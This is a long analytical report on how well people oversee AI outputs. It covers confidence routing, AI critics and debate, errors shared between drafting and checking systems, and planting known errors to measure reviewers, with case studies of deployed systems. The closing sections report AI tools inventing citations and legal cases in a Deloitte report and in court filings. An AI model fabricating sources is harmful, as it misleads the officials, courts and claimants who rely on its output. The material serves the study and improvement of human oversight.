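More than half of the AI's mistakes were in sentences it was confident about, so no person saw them. Under the best arrangement, these made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. Even perfect reviewers would have raised accuracy to only about 93.5 per cent. Sending the actual reviewers many more sentences would not have helped, because they were less accurate than the AI on sentences where it was more confident. Routing outperformed the AI alone only when the confidence cut-off was below 74 per cent. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes similarly from work on routing that the main limits are how cases are assigned and what help people get, rather than how accurate people are alone.

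The same cut-off can also send very different shares of answers to reviewers in different versions of a system. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared eight reasonable ways of setting it up. Accuracy varied little, from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but a rule that sent every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9 per cent of answers in one version and 41.0 per cent in another. Part of this range may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, since in some versions the score could relate to a word before the final answer. An agency could easily make the same mistake and find that its reviewers' workload had fallen to almost nothing after a change to the instructions.

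### Evidence without a verdict

Routing sends people the cases on which the AI is least reliable, so showing them its answer is risky. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 items sent to people. Seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items it got right, but made no significant difference on the items it got wrong, where people adopted its answer more than half the time.

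Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on their doubtful sentences. People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than people without help when it was wrong. Only a list of search results and quotations from websites, with no reasoning or verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy.

When the AI was right, people with that list were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without help. When the AI was wrong, people with the list did about as well as people without help (64.0 per cent with the list, 61.5 per cent without). A system can find the right passage but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a reader who sees only the passage may still reach the right one.

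This is good evidence that an aid can help people without specialist knowledge, at least when ordinary web pages contain the answer. The equivalent aid for the benefits officer would be the current rule and the relevant pages of the file, without the draft's conclusion, though she would still have to read them. *Show me the evidence* notes that in earlier studies few people opened the sources behind an AI's answer, although explanations with links sometimes reduced over-reliance.

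### AI critics and debate

An AI critic reads another system's output and points out possible mistakes. This can help because confirming a specific fault is often easier than finding it. For example, if a critic reports that page 61 of a file contains a doctor's letter, an officer who would never have read that far can open that page.

But critics also raise false alarms. Suppose that a critic flags 80 per cent of wrong drafts and 10 per cent of right ones, and that 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. It will flag 40 wrong drafts and 95 right ones, so about seven in ten flags are mistaken. An officer who knows the law can dismiss most of the mistaken flags. If an officer without that knowledge overturned every flagged draft, 105 wrong decisions would go out (95 overturned in error and 10 the critic missed), compared with 50 if nobody had checked.

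Jain and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by McAleese and colleagues with CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques. The model outperformed individual people, but a person working with the model did no better than the model alone. Jain and colleagues also note that more thorough critiques come with more invented faults. A critic's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false alarm rate.

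A critic's verdict can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a test in which researchers asked GPT-4, now an old model, whether pieces of code were insecure. Its answer changed in about one case in six when the researchers made trivial changes to names, and in about one in four when they added unrelated library functions.

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge needs to know less than the debaters. If one model argues that a claimant resigned without good reason, the other can quote a doctor's letter that supports the claimant. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate helps only when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't.

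In their own test of debate, people saw two complete arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. They were no more accurate than people without help, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong. Debate avoided the harm caused by showing one argument with its verdict, but perhaps because people ignored both sides. The models made their arguments simultaneously and never replied to each other, and the judges could search the web, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates in which only the debaters have read the file.

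### When the checker shares the errors

A second AI adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability. Let *b* be the probability that the drafting system makes an error on a particular file, and *t* the probability that the checker misses that error. The share of drafts that contain an error and pass the check is

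average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when the files that are hard for one system are also hard for the other. Suppose that half of the files are easy and half are hard. The drafting system gets 2 per cent of the easy files and 18 per cent of the hard ones wrong, and the checker misses 10 per cent of errors in easy files and 50 per cent in hard ones. In 1,000 files, 46 errors get through. Multiplying the drafting system's average error rate of 10 per cent by the checker's average miss rate of 30 per cent would predict only 30, because it ignores the fact that most of the errors are in the files where the checker is weakest.

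Yorke's experiment shows that agreement between versions of a system can be misleading. All eight versions of hers agreed on the label for each of about 900 questions, but 191 of those labels differed from the human coders' labels. If she had sent a person only the questions on which the versions disagreed, about half of the original version's errors would have gone unreviewed. All eight were versions of a single model, which makes shared mistakes more likely, and some of the human labels may be debatable.

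Using different models helps, but the models still share some errors. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents based on 23 models write 48 versions of the same program. Taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but the versions still tended to fail together where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Ghanem also cites research by Goel and colleagues suggesting that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

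A person may be a more independent checker than a second language model, since people and language models learn in different ways. But an officer who starts by reading the model's draft may adopt its assumptions, and is then likely to miss the errors that follow from them. Conventional software that recalculates a payment doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, but it can only check the arithmetic.

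### Planting known errors

An agency can measure an officer's detection rate by putting drafts with known errors in her ordinary queue and counting how many she catches. It must keep these drafts from reaching claimants. Ghanem recommends also including matched drafts without errors to show how often she overturns correct ones. Without them, an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

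Tests with few planted errors measure a reviewer's detection rate very imprecisely. An officer who catches 20 of 25 planted errors has a measured rate of 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 60 to 92 per cent. If the system gets 5 per cent of drafts wrong and she overturns 4 per cent of the correct ones, she has to catch more than 76 per cent of the errors to do more good than harm. That threshold falls inside the interval, so a test with 25 planted errors is too small to establish whether she meets it.

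| Planted errors | Caught | Approximate 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 60% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Planting more errors takes time if they are to stay rare. At 15 minutes a file, an officer reads about 32 files in an eight-hour day. If one file in 50 contains a planted error, she needs almost eight weeks to see 25 and about 31 weeks to see 100. Within two months, an agency could identify an officer who catches almost nothing, but it would have trouble ranking the others. It can learn about the checkpoint as a whole much faster, because 20 officers would see 500 planted errors in those eight weeks.

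Airport security uses a version of this method: software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage. In software security, the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had AI systems search real programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Ghanem reports that the systems found 54 of them, or 86 per cent. They also found 18 genuine flaws that nobody had known about, but nobody can calculate a detection rate for those because the total number of genuine flaws is unknown.

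A checker who scores well on planted errors may do worse on real ones. An officer could catch every wrong name and missing page that the agency inserts and still miss drafts that apply an outdated legal test. Ghanem proposes measuring this difference by dividing a checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. In the example with easy and hard files, the checker would miss 46 per cent of the system's errors and 30 per cent of errors planted evenly across the files, giving a ratio of about 1.5. An agency could make its planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes that came to light on appeal, but these would leave out the kinds that nobody notices. It would also have to keep changing the planted errors so that officers didn't learn to recognise them.

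Planted errors may improve review as well as measure it. Ghanem cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and regained their vigilance when its reliability varied. The agency also knows the answer to each planted case, so it can immediately tell the officer whether she was right. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, such feedback, combined with a bonus, doubled the share of wrong answers that people overrode.

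### Missing knowledge or missing attention

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output, forcing them to wait, or warning them that errors may have been planted only makes them pay more attention. These measures can help an officer who knows the rules but was skimming, but not one who never learned the rule that a draft misapplies. A low confidence score might make that officer suspicious, but she still wouldn't know what was wrong.

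The reviewer could get the missing knowledge from the text of the current rule, or from a critic that quoted it. She would still have to understand the rule well enough to compare it with the draft.

The help reviewers need may change as they learn. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of people, who now had more practice, average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. The evidence may at first have made up for a skill that people later acquired, such as searching the web well.

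An agency could find out why its officers missed planted errors by returning some of those drafts, telling the officers that each contains a mistake, and giving them as long as they want. Officers who then find the mistake probably needed more time or attention. Those who still can't find it need training or better evidence, or shouldn't be reviewing that kind of claim.

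## Deployed systems: what records and surveys show

An agency that has never planted errors in its drafts still has a record of which drafts its officers changed, but that record doesn't show which changes were right. To judge how well officers review drafts in a real workplace, researchers also need other information, such as a known fault in the system or an outcome that came to light later.

### How to read an override rate

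An override rate means little without the system's error rate. Suppose officers at each of three agencies change 500 of 10,000 drafts, an override rate of 5 per cent, but the agencies' systems have different error rates.

| Wrong drafts (of 10,000) | Errors the officers could have caught, at most | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 400 to 600 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 to 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 to 3,500 |

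If only 100 drafts were wrong, at least 400 of the changes made a correct draft wrong, so the agency would have done better without review. If 3,000 were wrong, the officers missed at least five-sixths of the errors. If 500 were wrong, the officers could have corrected every error or none of them, so the override rate doesn't show whether review helped.

The ranges come from a calculation. If *o* is the override rate, *e* the error rate and *d* the detection rate, officers fix a share *ed* of all drafts and introduce errors into a share *o* − *ed*. The share of wrong decisions after review is then *e* + *o* − 2*ed*, assuming that officers properly correct each error they catch. Since *ed* cannot be larger than either *e* or *o*, this share is at least the gap between the error rate and the override rate. A wide gap in either direction therefore means that many decisions are wrong after review,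 though many can also be wrong when the gap is narrow.

### Two systems that officials rarely overrode

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an automated system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored every piece of information from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

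A clerk could accept or refuse each profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics in which clerks overrode the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. If a tenth of the profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most about a tenth of the errors.

No published error rate shows how many were wrong, but there is good reason to doubt that the system was right 99 times in 100. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that its designers had used unreliable data about the unemployed, misapplied a psychometric model and defined a central variable badly. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses.

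The clerks had several reasons to leave a profile alone. AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. According to HIIG, the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. The ministry gave clerks the final say, but it had introduced the system partly to make decisions more uniform, and each override worked against that goal.

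Spain's VioGén system has a similar record, but its low override rate is harder to interpret. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer answers 35 questions about the case. VioGén then rates the risk of another attack on a five-level scale from negligible to extreme, and the rating determines how much protection she gets. Officials told The New York Times that officers accept the rating about 95 per cent of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, reprinted in The Star, 2024).

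That 95 per cent may describe practice from more than a decade ago, because *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, takes it from a 2014 study. Sanz Gallardo's legal article on the system, *IA que sugiere soluciones* (2026), repeats the figure and cites the audit as its source. Officials still gave the same number in 2024, so it may well have remained accurate, but the three mentions are not three separate measurements.

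VioGén's mistakes are also hard to count. Spain's interior ministry says that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. In 2024, 83 per cent of women with active cases had ratings that indicated little risk. If those proportions hold generally, 7 to 12 of every 100 women assessed receive such a rating and later report further harm, even though officers review the ratings and change about 5 in 100.

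But if 14 per cent of women rated at low risk are attacked again, the rating can describe the group fairly and still leave some of them badly exposed. An officer could identify those women only by knowing something about their cases that the rating leaves out. Successful overrides are also hard to recognise. If an officer raises a woman's rating, the police protect her and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the protection prevented an attack or wasn't needed.

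The most widely quoted evidence against VioGén suggests that its ratings help identify the women at greater risk. The New York Times found ratings for 98 women who were later killed by a partner or former partner, and the system had rated 55 of them (56 per cent) at negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of all women killed after an assessment, and the ministry has not released their ratings.) Among women with active cases, 83 per cent were rated at negligible or low risk. This implies that women with higher ratings were nearly four times as likely to be killed, even though they received more protection. The comparison is rough because the two percentages cover different years.

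The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that different partners committed others. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent since 2007. Other changes since then may explain part of that fall.

An override rate also misses what officers do before the rating appears. They fill in the questionnaire, so an officer who believes a woman is in danger could answer a borderline question in a way that raises her rating, and the record would show that he agreed with the system. Victims told The New York Times that women withhold information out of fear or shame. When that happens, the officer and the algorithm are missing the same facts, so it is almost impossible for the officer to catch the resulting error by reviewing the rating.

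Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the rating less when they are busier, and a police union told the newspaper that some officers are each responsible for more than 100 victims. Sanz Gallardo describes a 2025 reform that addresses the missing information by requiring officers to record the context of each case in interviews. The reform also adds individual protection plans and abolishes the "no risk" category.

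### Overrides that researchers could check

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether officials override a risk score in the right cases. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from administrative records. For the families at highest risk, the system also displayed a "mandatory" flag, and workers then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

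The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some of the model's inputs, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what workers did.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake, so they overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken flags. They did better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others.

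The investigations give some independent support for these choices. After visiting a family, a social worker decides whether to offer services. Among investigated families in the same range of displayed scores, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15 per cent of the rest. Nobody knows what social workers would have found in the families that the hotline turned away.

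The workers paid some attention to the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, and afterwards 71 per cent. Overriding a correct flag wasn't necessarily a mistake, because workers also had to consider what the caller said, recent investigations and the staff available.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to two factors. Workers could still open the records from which the model drew its inputs, and those records were correct even when the inputs were not. The workers had also learned to make these decisions without a score. In the terms used earlier, they had a cue and the expertise to interpret it. The study can't show whether workers hired after 2016, who always had a score, would do as well.

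The fault was also easier to catch than many others. A worker could see that a low score contradicted a long history of neglect in the records. If the model had used correct data but weighed it badly, the records might not have contradicted the score. Although workers corrected individual cases, they apparently did not identify the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have identified it if the tool had displayed its inputs. The county might also have found it sooner by looking for patterns in the overrides.

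Judges who overrode an algorithm's advice on bail did much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated whether judges' overrides made pretrial release decisions more accurate. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so they developed a method to correct for the missing outcomes.

In the study, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent outperformed it on accuracy and fairness. NBER, the economics institute that published the study, explains in its summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, that the data come from a single US city, so the proportions could differ elsewhere.

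Judges and hotline workers faced different kinds of error. A judge has to predict what a defendant will do, and nothing in the file can show that the algorithm's prediction is wrong. The studies also measured error differently, since De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions mainly with the score the model should have produced, while Angelova and colleagues compared them with estimates of what defendants did or would have done. A hotline worker could therefore get credit for agreeing with the corrected score even when the model itself was wrong.

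The bail study also shows why an average for a whole court or agency can mislead, since it can hide a few good reviewers among many poor ones with similar override rates. A court that knew which judges made good overrides could learn what they looked for. With only the override rate, it might discourage every judge from departing from the algorithm.

Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

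Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, if a released person commits a crime, a judge may expect more blame for having gone against the algorithm's advice than for having followed it. Judges may therefore sometimes agree with an algorithm to protect themselves, and training them to recognise automation bias would not remove that motive.

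### Code review under a productivity target

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of review. To change a program, a developer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the product. The system records who reviewed the request, what they wrote and whether anyone later reversed the change.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of all changes as written by AI.

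The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

| For every 100 changes submitted in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
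|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a human | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers did more work, and the number of changes with a written comment grew about as fast as the number of reviewers. Output grew twice as fast, which is the problem Naito's capacity argument predicts. As a result, about nine times as many changes went through without human review.

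This was partly the company's choice. Late in the study, it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Many of the unreviewed changes therefore didn't require human review. Approvals without comments are more ambiguous, because the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it.

The company's merge rate is weak evidence of which of these was more common, because it is a poor measure of overrides. Developers can abandon their own changes, and reviewers can have a change corrected before it is merged. The rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent while reviewers were reading a smaller share of the code, so counting unmerged changes as overrides might give the false impression that reviewers had become stricter.

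Reversals are more informative because they happen after review. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, when it should have risen if weaker review were letting many more defects through. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the fortnight after one of their AI-written changes was merged. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

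The evidence doesn't rule out a slower decline. A reversal happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change, so the reversal rate misses faults that nobody has found, faults that developers fix in other ways, and code that will be hard to maintain. Rapid growth also distorts the rate. If a company suddenly doubled its output and faults took three months to surface, the share of changes reversed would at first fall by half even if the code were no better. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than changes overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

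The company was also an unusually favourable place to adopt AI, with no limits on developers' AI spending. Open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and its reviews, provide a broader sample. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave equal weight to each contributor instead of each change. The gap may therefore reflect who uses AI most heavily rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

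Comments declined much more than reviews did. By June 2026, comments per line had fallen to 36 per cent of the early 2024 level on changes made with AI and to 46 per cent on other changes. Counting only whether a review took place would miss this decline. Fewer comments need not mean less attention, however, since automated tools may now point out small problems before a person looks. Bodkin and colleagues, who argue for audits that test whether developers understand their AI-written code, acknowledge that such measures cannot prove good or bad comprehension.

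Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code gets less scrutiny than human-written code. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source changes that people made with AI closed without explicit review, and those from developers who did not own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from AI coding agents were merged faster than human ones, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than similar changes by the same developer, and took about 20 per cent longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. The company's decline in review therefore seems to come from there being more to review, rather than from reviewers neglecting AI-written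 changes in particular.

### Breast screening that kept its human readers

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, provides the best evidence that people and AI can work well together in a real service. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, according to Lund University, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

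The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in the trial's earlier results, AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent and detected 29 per cent more cancers. Higher detection alone does not show that fewer dangerous cancers are missed, because some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm.

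The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), cover interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. These rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women.

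The difference of 11 women, which some news reports present as a 12 per cent reduction, could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than standard double reading by more than a set margin, and it found that it was not. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, standard reading caught 73.8 per cent of cancers and AI-supported reading caught significantly more. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer, so AI-supported reading did not find the extra cancers by raising more false alarms.

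This result is compatible with the earlier mammogram experiment, in which even very experienced radiologists did badly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That experiment tested how radiologists responded to planted errors, while the trial measured the overall effect of a working system, including the times when its advice was right. Radiologists who are bad at resisting wrong advice can still find more cancers with AI if wrong advice is rare enough.

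The work also differed from approving a draft because a radiologist still looked for cancer in every mammogram. The AI determined how many people read each one and suggested where to look. Unlike with routing, even the mammograms with the lowest scores had a human reader.

The trial did not compare the radiologists with the AI working alone, so it cannot show whether their review improved on the AI's results. It also cannot separate the benefit of the risk scores from that of the marks, or show how often a radiologist caught a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk.

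Screening also has an advantage over most other checkpoints because its serious misses usually come to light eventually. A woman whose cancer the readers overlooked is likely to develop symptoms, and the health service can then trace her earlier mammogram.

### What organisations say about their own checks

Surveys are more reassuring about human review than most of these records are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the UK's data protection regulator, cites government research on organisations that have adopted AI. Of these organisations, 84 per cent said they check the AI's outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent reported no oversight.

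Even taken at face value, these answers show that 17 per cent of adopters check outputs but do not claim to check them significantly. The figures don't show how many outputs a person looks at, what "significant" meant to those who answered, or whether checking ever changes a result. The Polish employment ministry could have truthfully answered that a clerk decided whether to accept every profile, even though clerks almost never changed one. In April 2026 the software company could have truthfully answered that its engineers review AI-written code, because they still reviewed about two-thirds of all changes, even though the amount of unreviewed code had increased about ninefold.

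Organisations also have a reason to give reassuring answers. The ICO cites another government survey in which 91 per cent of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. A manager who answers for a company may also know its review policy better than what its reviewers do in practice.

Differences between what organisations report and what they do can affect even the count of automated systems. In 2024, 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported using automated decision-making. The ICO uses that term for decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and it notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead. Each organisation judges for itself whether its human review is meaningful, so an agency may sincerely report that it doesn't automate decisions even if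 an officer signs every draft unread.

A 2024 Bank of England survey, cited by the ICO, found that 55 per cent of AI applications in financial firms involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent of those were fully autonomous. People had some part in the rest, which could mean anything from carefully reviewing each decision to occasionally looking at a dashboard.

People who do the work sometimes describe it more bluntly than their organisations do. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". They chose this one person's account to support their argument, but it is consistent with the fall in comments they measured.

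Surveys could get closer to the records if they included specific questions for reviewers, such as how many outputs they checked last week, how long they spent on each and how many they changed. The answers would still omit errors the reviewers never noticed.

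## Case reports: errors that passed a human check

Outsiders later notice some of the errors that reviewers miss, and a court, an inspector or a journalist works out how they got through. The resulting case reports show who was meant to check the output, what that person could have found and whom the organisation blamed.

Case reports can help separate neglected checks from impossible ones. A reviewer neglects a check if she had the documents, knowledge, time and authority to find the error but didn't look. The check is impossible if a careful person in her position would still have missed it. A benefits officer who signs a draft citing a non-existent law has neglected a check, but one without legal training may be unable to tell that a draft misapplies a real law.

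### A consultant's false references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cost A$440,000 and came out in July 2025. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that Deloitte's report cited three academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

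Deloitte's staff and the department's officials both had a chance to catch these errors before the department published the report, but Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, was the one who caught them. According to Cyber Daily, he found over a dozen fabricated points attributed to his own colleagues. Correspondence the department later released shows that a journalist then queried several references, including one to a 2021 book on welfare law, complete with a publisher and page numbers. Anyone could have searched for the title in a library catalogue, but Rudge had a reason to because he knew what his colleagues had written.

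Looking up references costs little compared with the price of the report. At three minutes each, looking up 150 references would take seven and a half hours. If 12 of them are false, someone who looks up 20 at random, which takes an hour, has about an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. A single invented reference would be reason enough to check the rest.

Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. DEWR (2025) says on its website that the new version makes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp found more than a dozen deletions and a rewritten reference list. VTNews' *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors* reports that the new version also discloses that Deloitte used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted on its own systems.

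According to BusinessNow, the firm and the department maintain that the corrections don't change the findings or recommendations. Rudge disagrees. PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* quotes him as saying that nobody can trust recommendations built on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". A false footnote shows that nobody compared the footnoted claim with its source, which is a reason to doubt that anyone checked the other claims. It doesn't make a conclusion wrong if that conclusion rests on other evidence, such as an inspection of the software.

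Checking the conclusions would also be much harder than checking the references. The review compared the department's software with its policies and business rules. An official who did not know both could easily have found the false book but might have had no way to find a mistake in the analysis.

### Invented cases before the English courts

In England, a claim against the London Borough of Haringey cited five court cases that did not exist. A very junior barrister had drafted it for Haringey Law Centre, where a solicitor was running the case with help from a paralegal. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that Mr Justice Ritchie strongly criticised the solicitors for calling the problem "minor citation errors" and "cosmetic errors". He ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs (the expense their conduct had caused the other side) and referred them to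 their regulators. He did not feel able to find that AI had invented the cases.

This check was neglected, whatever produced the citations. Looking up a case is one of the first things law students learn, and checking five would take perhaps 15 minutes. The barrister could have left the citations out, and the law centre could have refused to file the document. Inexperience might explain why she trusted a source she shouldn't have, but she was able to do the check.

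In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), two High Court judges considered whether to start proceedings for contempt of court, which can lead to prison, against two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases. One had done so in the Haringey claim and the other in a claim against Qatar National Bank. The judges decided not to start proceedings against either lawyer.

New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the judges also said heads of chambers (the offices barristers share), law firm partners and the profession's regulators must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. In future hearings like this, the court expects to ask whether leaders have done so. A firm may then have to explain what it did to prevent invented citations, as well as which employee failed to look them up.

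Such rulings have become common. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of them, and several sources have reported its total at different times.

| Date | Cases in the database | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| December 2025 | 690 | eDiscovery Today |
| June 2026 | 1,545 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

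The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the latest from Vaquill (2026), which reports that 1,492 of the cases are from the United States.

The total has more than tripled in ten months. More lawyers may be using AI, and opponents and judges may be looking harder for false citations, so the rise doesn't mean that lawyers have become three times as careless. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because few cases from 2023 and 2024 have come to light since. That argument is weak, since courts have little reason to search closed cases for false citations.

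Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, also leaves a lot out. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It excludes mere allegations, and an invented case that no opponent or judge noticed cannot appear. It therefore records only errors that lawyers missed but that were caught in court. Nobody has counted how many AI-assisted filings were accurate, so the total can't be converted into an error rate.

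### Two judges who withdrew their own orders

Two US federal judges, whose job includes catching lawyers' false citations, issued faulty AI-assisted rulings in 2025. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a June securities decision that misquoted its sources and attributed statements to the wrong litigants. Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew a July order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. His order attributed invented text to the law and named people who weren't parties to the case, according to The Washington Times (2025).

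ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that two judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, signed rulings that contained errors and withdrew them after litigants pointed the errors out. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on the New Jersey ruling, and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the Mississippi ruling.

Both judges had the authority and training to find these mistakes. It takes minutes to compare a quotation with the published law or check a name against the list of parties. But Wingate said the Mississippi court had posted an early draft that had not gone through the usual review by several lawyers or a check with citation software. This suggests a fault in how his office released documents as well as in how anyone read them.

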